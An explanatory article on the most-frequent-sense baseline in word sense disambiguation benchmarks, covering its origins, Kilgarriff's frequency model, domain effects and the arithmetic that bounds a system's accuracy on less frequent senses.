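# The most-frequent-answer baseline in disambiguation benchmarks, and the rare-sense tests that correct for it

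## What is a disambiguation benchmark, and what is the most-frequent-answer baseline?

A disambiguation benchmark tests how well a computer system can tell which of several meanings an expression has in its context. The expression may be an ordinary word, a person's name, a place name or a medical term. Most of the research concerns ordinary words, where the task is called word sense disambiguation (WSD). Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, traces the task to a 1949 memorandum on machine translation, in which Warren Weaver observed that replacing words one for one would not be adequate for literary texts.

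*Recent Trends in Word Sense Disambiguation* (Bevilacqua, Pasini and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the task with the word *bass*, which means low-frequency tones in "I can hear bass sounds" and a type of fish in "They like grilled bass." A test item made from the second sentence would consist of the sentence, with *bass* marked, and a numbered list of the word's dictionary meanings. The system returns one number, and a scoring program compares it with the gold label, which is the answer that human annotators marked as correct. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) uses this format to test 57 language models, and notes that it is easier than asking a model to state the meaning unaided because the right answer is always on the list.

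In *Moving Down the Long Tail of Word Sense Disambiguation with Gloss-Informed Biencoders*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2020) write word sense disambiguation as a function *f*(*w*, *c*) = *s*, which maps a word *w* in a context *c* to a sense *s* from *S*<sub>*w*</sub>, the set of candidate senses of *w*. In the "all-words" form of the task, a system does this for every noun, verb, adjective and adverb in a text.

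### The dictionary, the training corpus and the test set

Researchers call the fixed list of meanings a sense inventory. For English it is usually WordNet, a hand-made lexical database from Princeton. WordNet groups words that can express the same concept into sets of synonyms, called synsets, and a word has one sense for each synset it belongs to. Version 3.0, released in 2006, contains 117,659 synsets. Each has a gloss, a short dictionary definition such as "longing for something past" for *nostalgia*. A word is monosemous if it has one listed sense and polysemous if it has several, like the noun *line*, which has 29.

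With distinctions this fine, the gold label is partly a matter of judgement. Philippov and colleagues asked three professional lexicographers to recheck 363 items where a panel of language models disagreed with the gold label. One was the word *study* in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth." The existing label was "a detailed critical inspection", but all three lexicographers chose "a written document describing the findings", which fits the mention of a report in the next sentence of the text. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items for which no two lexicographers chose the same sense. Because the items were selected for their suspect labels, these numbers can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole benchmark.

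Systems that learn from examples need text already labelled with word senses. The standard English source is SemCor, a set of 352 documents with about 226,000 sense-labelled words. Its labels cover 33,362 different senses, but Bevilacqua and colleagues put its coverage of WordNet's synsets at only 22%. The documents come from the Brown Corpus, a 1960s collection, so some meanings that are now common, such as the computer sense of "mouse", never occur in them.

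The usual test set comes from *Word Sense Disambiguation* (Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli, 2017). Before then, research groups used different test sets and different versions of WordNet, so their systems were hard to compare. Raganato and colleagues converted five test sets from Senseval and SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, to one format and to WordNet 3.0. The combined set is called ALL.

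| Test set | Items | Candidate senses per item, on average | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2 | 2,282 | 5.4 | 3 documents; nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs |
| Senseval-3 | 1,850 | 6.8 | an editorial, a news story and a work of fiction |
| SemEval-2007 | 455 | 8.5 | 3 documents; nouns and verbs only |
| SemEval-2013 | 1,644 | 4.9 | 13 documents; nouns only |
| SemEval-2015 | 1,022 | 5.5 | 4 documents on biomedicine, mathematics and computing, and social issues |
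| ALL | 7,253 | 5.8 | the five sets together |

ALL includes some monosemous words, which have only one listed sense, so any system that picks from the list gets them right. In 2022, Maru and colleagues released ALL_NEW, a corrected version with 4,917 items. It leaves out monosemous words and all of SemEval-2007, which researchers conventionally use to tune their systems.

### How answers become a score

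Accuracy is the share of items that a system gets right. WSD papers more often report micro-F1, which also allows for systems that leave some items blank. If a system answers *A* of a test's *N* items and gets *C* right, its precision is *C*/*A*, its recall is *C*/*N*, and its F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*C*/(*A* + *N*). For example, a system that answers 800 of 1,000 items and gets 600 right has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 66.7%. If a system answers every item, *A* equals *N*, so F1 equals *C*/*N*, which is accuracy. Most current systems do answer every item, so F1 and accuracy are usually the same.

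"Micro" means pooling the counts across all items, so every item has equal weight. A sense with fifty items therefore has fifty times the weight in the score of a sense with one.

### How systems choose a sense

Most of the systems that matter for these benchmarks work in one of three ways. A classifier trained on sense labels learns from SemCor which contexts go with which senses. It treats each sense as a category with no definition attached, so it has no basis for choosing a sense that is missing from its training data. Gloss-based systems compare the context with the definitions instead. Blevins and Zettlemoyer built one such system, BEM, from two copies of the pretrained language model BERT. One copy turns the word in its sentence into a vector, and the other turns each candidate sense's gloss into a vector. BEM then picks the sense whose vector has the largest dot product with the word's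 vector. It also trains on SemCor, but it can pick a sense that SemCor lacks because it needs only a gloss for that sense. Prompted language models can work without any sense-labelled training data. The researcher puts the sentence and the numbered glosses into the prompt, and the model replies with a number. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025) compared such models with specialised systems. On ALL_NEW, according to Philippov and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 83.2 and ConSeC, a strong gloss-based system, scored 83.0. By September 2026 the best model in their own tests reached 95.6% on a further corrected version with 4,861 items.

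### Two versions of the baseline

The most frequent sense (MFS) baseline assigns each word its most frequent sense, regardless of the sentence. If that sense of *bass* is the fish, the baseline gives that answer even when *bass* means a low tone. Blevins and Zettlemoyer write the baseline as a function of the word *w* alone.

The baseline commonly chooses a word's sense in one of two ways. The simpler one takes the first sense listed in WordNet, which is meant to be the most frequent, and needs no training data. The other counts the labels in a training corpus, normally SemCor, and takes the sense with the highest count. *Word Sense Disambiguation*, from the results-tracking site NLP-progress, notes that the computer device is the fourth sense of *mouse* in WordNet. That sense does not occur in SemCor, so both versions are wrong whenever a text mentions a computer mouse.

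On ALL, Raganato and colleagues measured 65.2 for WordNet's first sense and 64.8 for the most common sense in SemCor. The two scores are predictably close, since WordNet's ordering is itself based on sense-labelled text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer list 65.5 for the SemCor version under the heading ALL, next to 65.2 for WordNet's first sense, which makes the SemCor version look stronger. But averaging Raganato and colleagues' scores for the separate test sets, weighted by number of items, gives 65.5 for the four sets other than SemEval-2007. WordNet's first sense gets 65.9 on those four sets, so it leads by about 0.4 points whether or not SemEval-2007 is included.

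The choice of version can matter far more than that. *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources to Disambiguate Word Sense* (Ng and Lee, 1996) tested both on 191 frequent and highly ambiguous nouns and verbs. On texts from the Brown Corpus, WordNet's first sense was right 40.5% of the time and the most common sense in the training data 47.1%. On articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, the figures were 44.8% and 63.7%. Much of the gap is probably because Ng and Lee drew their training sentences from the same two sources as their test sentences, so the training counts reflected the newspaper's use of words better than WordNet's general ordering did. A system that scored 55% on the newspaper articles would have been about ten points above the WordNet baseline and almost nine below the training-data baseline.

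Many of the systems that researchers compare with the rule also use it themselves. A classifier trained only on SemCor cannot choose a sense for a word that never appears there, and Raganato and colleagues calculated that such a system could score at most 91.5 on ALL. These systems commonly answer with WordNet's first sense for those words. Some systems rely on this fallback much more. Babelfy, which searches a network of related concepts and needs no sense-labelled training data, used the first sense for 63% of all items.

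### Where the baseline came from

The idea of judging WSD systems against this rule goes back to *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs* (Gale, Church and Yarowsky, 1992). Gale and colleagues had recently reported on two disambiguation programs that they thought were remarkably good, but they found little in the literature that would let them prove it. For example, another researcher had reported 70% on the word *interest*, and nobody could say whether that was good or bad. Gale and colleagues proposed calculating the score of a "straw man" that ignored the context and always gave the most likely sense. They called this score the lower bound and hoped that any reasonable system would generally beat it.

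Kilgarriff (2004), in *How Dominant is the Commonest Sense of a Word?*, gives the average baseline reported by Gale and colleagues as 70%. In the original paper, that figure is the average for twelve words that earlier studies had discussed, ranging from 48% for *bow* to 96% for *issue*. Gale and colleagues warned that words from the literature tend to be the difficult ones, so they also drew a random sample of 97 words, of which 67 had a single sense. On the other 30, the baseline averaged 75% if each word counts once and 81% if each occurrence counts once. Including the 67 single-sense words raises these averages to 92% and 93%. Their abstract gives 75% as the estimate of the lower bound.

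All of these figures somewhat overstate how well the rule performs. Gale and colleagues saw no obvious way to estimate each word's most likely sense in advance, so they decided to "cheat" and took it from the test set. No rule that gives one fixed answer per word can score higher on the same items. The versions that later became standard fix their answers beforehand. They are also applied to WordNet's long lists of senses, whereas most of the 30 words in the 1992 sample had between two and four senses.

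"Lower bound" is a loose name for the baseline, because some systems score below it. One of Gale and colleagues' programs got 94% on *issue*, two points below the baseline. Kilgarriff cites a Senseval-2 task in which the best system without access to sense frequencies scored 40%, while always choosing the most common sense would have scored 48%. Beating the baseline is also not always the right aim. Gale and colleagues had helped lexicographers look for extremely unusual uses of words, and found that a lexicographer may be happy with a long list of candidates even if only a few are genuine. A program tuned for that job could easily look worse than the baseline.

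The paper also set an upper bound, the rate at which human judges agree with one another. In an experiment by Julia Jorgensen, people who sorted sentences by the sense of a word agreed only 68% of the time. That is below the baseline's 75%, so a test with such judges could hardly show that any system was better than the baseline. Gale and colleagues raised agreement to 96.8% by asking an easier question, whether two uses of a word have the same sense.

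Their judges also confirmed that a word nearly always keeps one sense throughout a single text. This suggested that a program could be checked quickly, without gold labels, by seeing whether it gives a word the same sense throughout an article. But the MFS baseline passes this check perfectly because it never changes its answer for a word. Gale and colleagues wrote that they needed a second measure to penalise systems that give every instance of a word the same sense, and that they had not yet found a quick one.

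## Why does one sense account for most uses of a word?

The most frequent sense baseline does well because people use the senses of a word very unevenly. For example, WordNet lists ten senses for *plant*, but Blevins and Zettlemoyer point out that two of them cover 90% of the word's uses in SemCor and only five occur there at all. The baseline still scores below 90% on *plant* because it always picks the same one of the two common senses.

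Su, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Rare and Zero-shot Word Sense Disambiguation using Z-Reweighting* that 73.5% of the labelled words in SemCor carry their most common sense. This figure includes words with only one sense. They also treated WordNet's first sense as the most common, and WordNet's order comes from SemCor itself, so the share would probably be lower in other text.

Kilgarriff wanted to know how unevenly a word's uses should, in general, be divided among its senses. The labelled corpora were too small to measure this directly, so he built a mathematical model from word frequencies, which are much easier to count.

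### A model built from word frequencies

The model starts from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency in a corpus is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the first. Most words are therefore rare. About *k*/(*x*(*x* + 1)) words occur exactly *x* times, where *k* is a constant, so about *k*/2 words occur once, *k*/6 occur twice, and only *k*/10,100 occur a hundred times.

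Kilgarriff assumed that senses follow the same law as words. He also assumed that every use of a word has exactly one sense and that a word's senses are unrelated, so a two-sense word is a random pair from all the senses in the corpus. He called the last two assumptions "patently untrue", and he did not claim that senses really have the same distribution as words. The assumptions made the calculation possible, and he could check the result against data afterwards.

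A two-sense word that occurs 101 times could split 100 to 1 or 51 to 50. The number of pairs of senses that give a 100-to-1 split is *k*/(100 × 101) × *k*/2, or *k*²/20,200. For a 51-to-50 split, the number is *k*/(51 × 52) × *k*/(50 × 51), or *k*²/6,762,600. The 100-to-1 split is therefore about 335 times as likely. Senses that occur 100 times are about a quarter as numerous as senses that occur 50 times, but senses that occur once are about 1,300 times as numerous as senses that occur 51 times.

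Real word frequencies don't fit the simple law exactly, so Kilgarriff repeated the calculation with smoothed counts from the Brown Corpus. In that corpus, 16,278 words occur once and about 11 occur 100 times, which makes 179,546 possible pairs with a 100:1 split. About 43 words occur 50 times and about 42 occur 51 times, which makes 1,805 possible pairs with a 51:50 split, so the 100:1 split is still about 99 times as likely.

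The expected share of the commoner sense is an average over all possible splits, in which each split counts in proportion to the number of pairs that produce it. If *V*(*m*) is the number of senses that occur *m* times, the expected share for a word with an odd number of uses *n* is

Σ *V*(*m*) *V*(*n* − *m*) (*m*/*n*) ÷ Σ *V*(*m*) *V*(*n* − *m*),

where both sums run from *m* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n* − 1. An even *n* needs one more term, for the case where both senses are equally common. For a two-sense word with 100 uses, the answer is 92.1% with the Brown counts and 94.6% with counts from the British National Corpus (BNC), which has about 90 million words of written text. With 500 uses it is about 98% in both cases. Extra senses lower the share: at 100 uses, the model gives 83% to 87% for words with three senses and 74% to 77% for words with four.

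### How well the model fits SemCor

To test the model, Kilgarriff grouped the words in SemCor by frequency and by how many of their senses occur there. For each group, the table compares the average share of uses that belong to a word's most common sense with the share predicted from the BNC counts.

| Uses of the word | Two senses, model | Two senses, SemCor | Three senses, model | Three senses, SemCor |
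|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.2% | 73.6% (55 words) | 58.9% | 64.6% (41 words) |
| About 25 | 88.9% | 79.8% (96 words) | 74.2% | 68.1% (70 words) |
| About 50 | 92.3% | 83.1% (45 words) | 81.8% | 72.4% (59 words) |
| About 100 | 94.6% | 79.4% (16 words) | 87.0% | 77.8% (24 words) |

The most common sense dominates in SemCor, but mostly by less than the model predicts. For two-sense words with about 100 uses, its average share is 15 points below the prediction. That average comes from only 16 words, and it is lower than the average for two-sense words with about 50 uses, although the model predicts that the share should rise with the number of uses. The share does rise steadily for three-sense words.

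For words with ten uses and three senses, SemCor's figure is higher than the model's prediction. I would not conclude much from this difference, because the prediction itself looks wrong.

For words with four senses and ten uses, Kilgarriff lists exactly 40% with both sets of counts. But working through every way to divide those uses among the senses under the simple law gives about 52%. The same calculation for three senses gives about 65%, almost the same as SemCor's figure.

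Kilgarriff attributes the lower figures in SemCor to how lexicographers decide which meanings to list as separate senses. *Generous* can describe people who give a lot of money, large helpings of food, or a kind disposition. These meanings overlap, so a lexicographer makes "kind disposition" a separate sense only if it is fairly common. The two meanings of *pike*, the fish and the weapon, are unrelated, so a dictionary must list both, however rare one of them is. Words like *generous* therefore tend to have senses of more similar frequency, but the model treats every word like *pike*.

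He also suggested that the *pike* kind of ambiguity matters more to practical language systems. If so, the skew that affects those systems may be closer to the model's. The suggestion is plausible, but he gave no data for it, and a test that uses WordNet's senses includes both kinds of ambiguity.

The model derives the skew in senses from the skew in words, so it doesn't explain why some words are so much more common than others. Su and colleagues cite Zipf's explanation that people prefer common words because communicating with them takes less effort.

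### Corpus size and the choice of test words

The share of the most common sense grows with the number of uses because a larger corpus changes which words count as having two senses, though it does not change the ratio between a word's senses. Kilgarriff ignored senses that never occur in the corpus. If a word has its second sense once in every 200 uses, a corpus with 50 uses of the word would usually lack that sense, and the word would count as having one sense. With 2,000 uses, about ten would have the second sense, and the word would join the two-sense group with 99.5% of its uses in the most common sense. Many of the senses added in this way occur only once, and a single use of a second sense leaves the most common sense with a larger share when the word has 100 uses (99%) than when it has 10 (90%).

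Kilgarriff concluded that small labelled corpora understate how much one sense dominates a word's uses. SemCor has only 220 words with more than 50 uses, so the most common sense's average share rarely exceeds 90% there. The conclusion holds for averages over words that show at least two senses in the corpus. But a small test set does not necessarily understate the baseline's score, because a sense that makes up 95% of a word's uses should also make up about 95% of them in a small random sample.

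The choice of test words can hide the skew more directly. In a "lexical-sample" test, the organisers pick a set of words and then collect sentences for each one. A word with an even split between senses looks like a much better choice than one with the same sense in 99 of its 100 sentences, although the model predicts that the second kind is far more common. When Kilgarriff organised the English test for the first Senseval, he tried to counter this by including *amazing*, which had only one sense in the dictionary. Every use turned out to have that sense, and everyone else was puzzled that the word was in the test.

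Later results fit his argument. *Unsupervised Acquisition of Predominant Word Senses* (McCarthy, Koeling and colleagues, 2007) reports that the baseline scored 47.6% on the Senseval-2 lexical sample and 57.0% on running text. Senseval-3 had a smaller gap in the same direction. Part of the difference probably has another cause, since running text also contains words with only one sense.

### The commonest sense depends on the text

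A word's most common sense depends on the body of text. Hauer, Luan and Kondrak (2018), in *You Shall Know the Most Frequent Sense by the Company it Keeps*, give the example of *bank*, which would more often mean the side of a river in a geography text than in general English.

SemCor is also too small to show which sense of many words is most common. Hauer and colleagues found that the median word in it occurs only twice. *Tiger* occurs once as the animal and once as an audacious person, and WordNet, which breaks ties arbitrarily, listed the person first. *Embryo* does not occur at all, and its first sense in WordNet was a rudimentary plant.

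McCarthy, Koeling and colleagues (2004), in *Finding Predominant Word Senses in Untagged Text*, developed a way to find a word's most common sense without labelled examples. Their program first parses a large corpus and finds the 50 nouns whose grammatical contexts are most similar to those of the target noun. These neighbours reflect the target's senses, so if *star* mostly means a celebrity in the corpus, words such as *actor* will be among its closest neighbours. The program then divides each neighbour's similarity score among the target's senses, according to how closely each sense is related to that neighbour in WordNet, and picks the sense with the highest total.

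The 2007 study gives an example with four neighbours of *star*: *actor* (similarity 0.22), *footballer* (0.12), *planet* (0.08) and *circle* (0.03). *Actor*'s WordNet scores for the four senses of *star* total 0.46, of which the celebrity sense accounts for 0.42. The celebrity sense therefore gets 0.42/0.46 of *actor*'s 0.22, or about 0.20. Adding its portions from the other neighbours gives 0.3145. The celestial body gets 0.0687, the sign of the zodiac 0.0390 and the shape 0.0277, so the program picks the celebrity sense.

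McCarthy and colleagues' program used the British National Corpus to find the most common sense of each word. Its choice matched SemCor's most common sense for 54% of 2,595 ambiguous nouns, compared with 32% for random choice. Hauer and colleagues later reached 58.5% on a similar set of nouns by using the words that most often appear in the same sentence as the target. On the Senseval-2 nouns, always choosing the sense found by McCarthy and colleagues' program gave a precision of 64%, compared with 69% for always choosing SemCor's first sense.

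Some of the method's apparent errors may not be errors. In SemCor, the tobacco pipe ties for first place among the senses of *pipe*, while the method chose the tube that carries water or gas. SemCor's texts are older than the BNC's and include more fiction, so both answers may be right for their own corpus. The method is most useful where SemCor has little data. For nouns with at most five occurrences in SemCor, one version of the method in the 2007 study got 65.0% of uses right, compared with 42.5% for SemCor's first sense.

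McCarthy and colleagues also ran the program on Reuters news stories about finance and sport. The top sense of *tie* was neckwear in the BNC, an affiliation in the finance stories and a draw in the sports stories. The top sense of *goal* changed from an aim to a score in the sports stories. The researchers expected *share* to mean a stock certificate in the finance stories. That sense moved up the ranking, but the top sense was the same in all three corpora.

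These rankings were the program's own output, so they could not show whether the senses had changed. Koeling, McCarthy and Carroll (2005), in *Domain-Specific Sense Distributions and Predominant Sense Acquisition*, tested this by having linguistics students label, for each of 40 nouns, about 100 sentences from each of the three corpora. SemCor's first sense was right for 33.9% of the uses in finance and 16.3% in sport, where random choice would have scored 19.4%. The senses the program found in text from the same domain scored 49.9% and 43.7%.

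The choice of words partly explains the size of this effect. Seventeen of the nouns had both a sporting and a financial sense, and most of the others were especially common in one of the two domains. Koeling and colleagues also compared the program's rankings for all ambiguous nouns in SemCor, and about a third had a different top sense in finance or sport than in the BNC. The 2007 study found much less change for verbs, probably because most verb senses do not belong to any particular subject. It also found similar results with text that a classifier had assigned to each domain, so the documents do not need to be sorted by hand.

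### Finding the domain's commonest sense, or reading each sentence

Kilgarriff thought finding the most common sense of a word in a domain could be more useful than disambiguating each use. If one sense nearly always dominates, a system that chooses it by default can gain little from analyzing the sentence. Commercial machine translation already worked this way, using a separate dictionary for each subject, so many ambiguities never arose. Systems could not do the same in the Senseval tests, because the tests supplied at most a few sentences around each word. Kilgarriff wanted future tests to give credit for this approach.

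Agirre, Lopez de Lacalle and Soroa (2009), in *Knowledge-Based WSD on Specific Domains*, tested the idea fairly directly on Koeling and colleagues' data. Their program treats WordNet as a network of linked senses. It spreads weight along the links from a set of context words and picks the sense of the target word that receives the most. One version used the text around each use as context. The other used a list of related words from the whole corpus, such as *manager*, *captain* and *team* for *coach* in the sports stories, so it gave every use of the word the same answer.

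| How the sense is chosen | BNC | Sport | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sense in SemCor | 34.9% | 19.6% | 37.1% |
| Separately for each use, from its context | 43.8% | 35.6% | 46.9% |
| Once for the whole corpus, from related words | 37.7% | 51.5% | 59.3% |
| True commonest sense in the test data | 52.0% | 77.8% | 82.3% |

In both domains, giving one answer for the whole corpus scored at least 12 points higher than deciding each use separately. Agirre and colleagues found the opposite in the BNC, which covers many subjects. The last row helps explain the difference. The most common sense covers about four fifths of uses within a domain, but only about half in the BNC. The answers in that row come from the test items, as they did in Gale and colleagues' original baseline.

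Context still matters within a domain. Koeling and colleagues found that only five of the 40 nouns had a single sense in the sports stories and only seven in the finance stories. *Return* meant a tennis stroke in 19% of its uses in sport, far more than in the other corpora but not enough to make it the most common sense. Agirre and Lopez de Lacalle (2009), in *Supervised Domain Adaption for WSD*, measured how much context can add. A classifier trained on labelled sentences from the BNC scored 53.9% in sport and 62.9% in finance, far below the score for always choosing a word's true most common sense in the domain. The same type of classifier scored 85.1% and 87.0% when trained on labelled sentences from the domain, about five to seven points better than always choosing the most common sense. So Kilgarriff's argument holds best where nobody has labelled text from the domain.

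Results on complete documents are more mixed. Agirre, Lopez de Lacalle and colleagues (2010) organised *SemEval-2010 Task 17*, which used texts about the environment in four languages and supplied extra documents on the subject, much as Kilgarriff had wanted. In English, WordNet's first sense scored 50.5%, and the best system reached 55.5% using about a hundred domain examples that its developers had labelled by hand. Systems also beat the first sense in Dutch and Italian, where lexicographers had ordered the senses by intuition. The organisers report in their abstract that systems beat this baseline in all four languages, but in Chinese the best system scored 55.9% and the baseline 56.2%.

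*SemEval-2015 Task 13* (Moro and Navigli, 2015) used texts on medicine, computing and social issues, yet no system that attempted all the English items beat the baseline of choosing each word's general first sense. The baseline scored 67.5% and the best system 65.8%. It helps explain this result that even specialist documents contain many ordinary words whose senses are distributed much as they are elsewhere. When Agirre and colleagues split their nouns on this basis, SemCor's first sense was right for 79.0% of finance uses among the words with a similar distribution and 8.4% among the rest.

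## How much of a score can be earned without reading the sentence?

The MFS baseline gets an item right exactly when the gold label is the word's most frequent sense, so its score is *p*, the share of such items in the test set. In *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022) counted 2,525 items in ALL whose gold label is not WordNet's first sense. That leaves 4,728 of the 7,253 items, so *p* is 65.2%, the same score Raganato and colleagues got by running the baseline. If an item had more than one accepted label, Maru and colleagues counted it as a first-sense item when any of those labels was the first sense.

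The value of *p* affects every other system's score too. Let *a*<sub>M</sub> be a system's accuracy on the items whose gold label is the most frequent sense (MFS items), and *a*<sub>L</sub> its accuracy on the rest (LFS items). If the system answers every item, its overall accuracy *A* is

*A* = *p* × *a*<sub>M</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *a*<sub>L</sub>.

For the baseline, *a*<sub>M</sub> is 100% and *a*<sub>L</sub> is zero. A system that uses the sentence will get some LFS items right but will usually get some MFS items wrong, and it beats the baseline only if it gains more items than it loses. ALL has 1.87 MFS items for every LFS item, so a system that gets 10% of the MFS items wrong has to get 18.7% of the LFS items right to match the baseline, and one that gets 20% wrong needs 37.4%.

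A system that scores 79 may have earned more than the 14 points above the baseline, by finding good evidence in the sentence for the most frequent sense when that sense was correct. But a system that ignored the sentence would have given the same answer, so success on those items is weak evidence of disambiguation.

### Words with only one sense

ALL has 1,301 monosemous items, 18% of the total, and the baseline gets all of them right. It gets 3,427 of the other 5,952 items right, or 57.6%.

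Other systems' scores fall too, but by less. BEM, the gloss-based system that scored 79.0 on ALL, would score about 74.4 on the ambiguous items alone. Its lead over the baseline would grow from 13.8 points to 16.8, because the same lead in items would be a larger share of a smaller test. Leaving out the monosemous items widens the gap between any two systems by about 22%, as long as both get those items right.

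Comparing baseline scores can be misleading when test sets treat monosemous words differently. Philippov and colleagues list a baseline of 65.2 for ALL and 61.6 for lexEN, their corrected test set, which has no monosemous words. Although the lexEN figure is lower, correcting the labels raised the baseline from 58.9 to 61.6 on the same 4,861 items.

Even when words with only one sense are excluded, always choosing the most frequent sense does far better than chance. When Philippov and colleagues listed each word's senses in order of frequency, always choosing the first option scored 61.6%, about 36 points more than the 25.2% it scored when they put the senses in random order.

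### Parts of speech, test sets and coarser senses

The baseline's score varies considerably by part of speech. The table compares Raganato and colleagues' scores for WordNet's first sense with the scores Blevins and Zettlemoyer reported for BEM.

| Part of speech | Items in ALL | Candidate senses per item | First sense | BEM | BEM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 4,300 | 4.8 | 67.6 | 81.4 | 13.8 |
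| Verbs | 1,652 | 10.4 | 50.3 | 68.5 | 18.2 |
| Adjectives | 955 | 3.8 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 8.7 |
| Adverbs | 346 | 3.1 | 80.9 | 87.9 | 7.0 |

WordNet divides verbs very finely; *keep*, for example, has 22 senses, six of which concern possession or its transfer. BEM scores lowest on verbs and highest on adverbs, but ranking the parts of speech by its lead over the baseline gives exactly the opposite order. Its high score on adverbs could therefore be misleading, because that is where it improves on the baseline least.

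On the five test sets in ALL, always choosing the first sense scores 66.8 on Senseval-2, 66.2 on Senseval-3, 55.2 on SemEval-2007, 63.0 on SemEval-2013 and 67.8 on SemEval-2015. SemEval-2007 has the lowest baseline and the most candidate senses per item (8.5), and Raganato and colleagues concluded that this rule does badly on highly ambiguous words. The number of senses doesn't explain everything, because SemEval-2013 has the fewest candidates per item (4.9) but a lower baseline than Senseval-3 (6.8 candidates). SemCor also covers the vocabulary of SemEval-2013 least well of the five. A system limited to the words in SemCor could score at most 88.6 there, so WordNet's ordering may rest on less evidence for these words.

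Merging similar senses raises the baseline. Philippov and colleagues grouped the 10,412 candidate senses in lexEN into 6,505 broader concepts and accepted any answer in the same group as the gold label. This raised the baseline from 61.6 to 76.6 and BEM's score from 79.7 to 91.0, so BEM's lead shrank from 18.1 points to 14.4. A score of 91 on merged senses therefore can't be fairly compared with a baseline for WordNet's original senses.

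### What a score guarantees about the less frequent senses

By 2022 several systems had scored above 80% on the standard tests. Maru and colleagues note that researchers often treated 80% as human performance, because it was the highest recorded rate of agreement between annotators. However, a system can score above 80% overall and still do much worse on LFS items.

The identity shows how much less. Accuracy on the MFS items cannot be above 100%, so *A* is at most *p* + (1 − *p*) × *a*<sub>L</sub>. Rearranging this gives a minimum for accuracy on the LFS items:

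*a*<sub>L</sub> ≥ (*A* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

BEM scored 79.0 on ALL, so it got about 1,523 items wrong. Even if all of these errors were among the 2,525 LFS items, it got at least 1,002 LFS items right, or 39.7%. A system scoring 80% could get as few as (80 − 65.2) / (100 − 65.2), or 42.5%, of the LFS items right, so it could reach the supposed human level while getting most of them wrong.

The 39.7% minimum assumes that BEM makes no mistakes on MFS items. It does make some, so its accuracy on the other items must be higher to reach the same total. Maru and colleagues measured this accuracy directly at 50.5%, and Blevins and Zettlemoyer at 52.6%. The total sets no useful upper limit on this accuracy, since it is arithmetically possible that all 1,523 errors are on MFS items.

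By the formula, BEM's accuracy on less frequent senses is at least 42.6% for nouns, 36.6% for verbs, 33.9% for adjectives and 36.6% for adverbs. The minimum is the same for verbs and adverbs, even though BEM's overall score is 68.5 on verbs and 87.9 on adverbs.

The formula is most informative for systems with very high scores. GPT-5.5, the best model in Philippov and colleagues' tests, scored 95.6% on lexEN, where *p* is 61.6%. It must have got at least 88.5% of the LFS items right, so reliance on frequent senses alone cannot explain its score. For a system at or below the baseline, the minimum is zero or negative and gives no information. *p* also has to come from the same items and labels as the score. Using 65.2%, the figure for ALL, would lower GPT-5.5's minimum to 87.4%.

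### Why the gaps between systems look small

If two systems are equally accurate on the MFS items, their overall scores differ by only (1 − *p*) times the difference in their accuracy on the LFS items. On ALL, 1 − *p* is about a third.

Two systems that Maru and colleagues tested come very close to this case. ESCHER reads the sentence together with the glosses of all the candidate senses and picks the gloss that fits. SyntagRank searches a network of linked senses and does not train on labelled text. ESCHER scored 80.7 overall and SyntagRank 71.7, a difference of 9.0 points. On the LFS items they scored 55.2 and 29.5, a difference of 25.7 points. These figures put both systems at about 94% on the MFS items.

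A one-point lead on ALL can thus reflect a lead of nearly three points on the LFS items, or no lead there at all if the system is better only on the MFS items. If one system is better on the LFS items and the other on the MFS items, the differences partly cancel, and losing one point on the MFS items outweighs gaining 1.8 points on the LFS items. Researchers who choose between designs by total score will therefore tend to favour those that rarely depart from the most frequent sense.

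Merging senses makes this worse. When *p* is 76.6%, as in the coarser version of lexEN, a difference in score on the LFS items changes the total by less than a quarter as much.

### Systems that lost to the baseline

Many early systems gained less on the LFS items than they lost on the others. Kilgarriff's *English Lexical Sample Task Description* gives the full results of the Senseval-2 task, in which the best system without sense frequencies scored 40% and the baseline scored 48%. The next-best system of that kind to answer every item scored 29%, and one system that did use training data scored only 42%. Another system without labelled data had a precision of 58%, above the baseline, but it answered only 55% of the items and so got about 32% of the whole test right.

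The 40% was still much better than random choice, which scored 14%, so the system was getting useful information from the sentences. But it had no information about how often each sense occurs, which the baseline depends on. The organisers recognised this difference and listed the most-frequent-sense rule as a baseline for systems with training data. The system's loss to that baseline showed that knowing the frequencies helped more than what it could learn from context.

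McCarthy and colleagues compared the best systems in Senseval-2 and Senseval-3 with the baseline. The figures are recall, the share of all items a system got right.

| Test | Baseline | Best system described as supervised | Best system described as unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2, all words | 57.0% | 69.0% | 45.1% |
| Senseval-2, lexical sample | 47.6% | 64.2% | 40.1% |
| Senseval-3, all words | 61.5% | 65.1% | 58.2% |
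| Senseval-3, lexical sample | 55.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% |

Supervised systems learn from labelled examples, and unsupervised ones are supposed to do without them. The table classifies each system as its developers did. The system listed as unsupervised that beat the baseline by more than ten points in the Senseval-3 lexical sample used hand-labelled training data to build its glosses.

The best supervised systems beat the baseline by more in the lexical-sample tests, where the organisers supplied training examples for each word, than in the all-words tests. In the Senseval-3 all-words test, only five of 26 systems beat the baseline, the best by less than four points. *Unsupervised WSD by Finding the MFS Using Context as a Dynamic Thesaurus* (Tejada-Cárcamo et al., 2010) found that always choosing the most frequent sense would have ranked among the top four systems in the results it examined.

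### One rule, several scores

The number of systems that beat the baseline depends partly on how researchers calculate the baseline. The 61.5% for Senseval-3 is an average of two published figures, calculated with different treatments of multiword phrases. *Refining the most frequent sense baseline* (Preiss, Dehdari and colleagues, 2009) reports scores from 32% to 66% on the same test using nominally the same rule.

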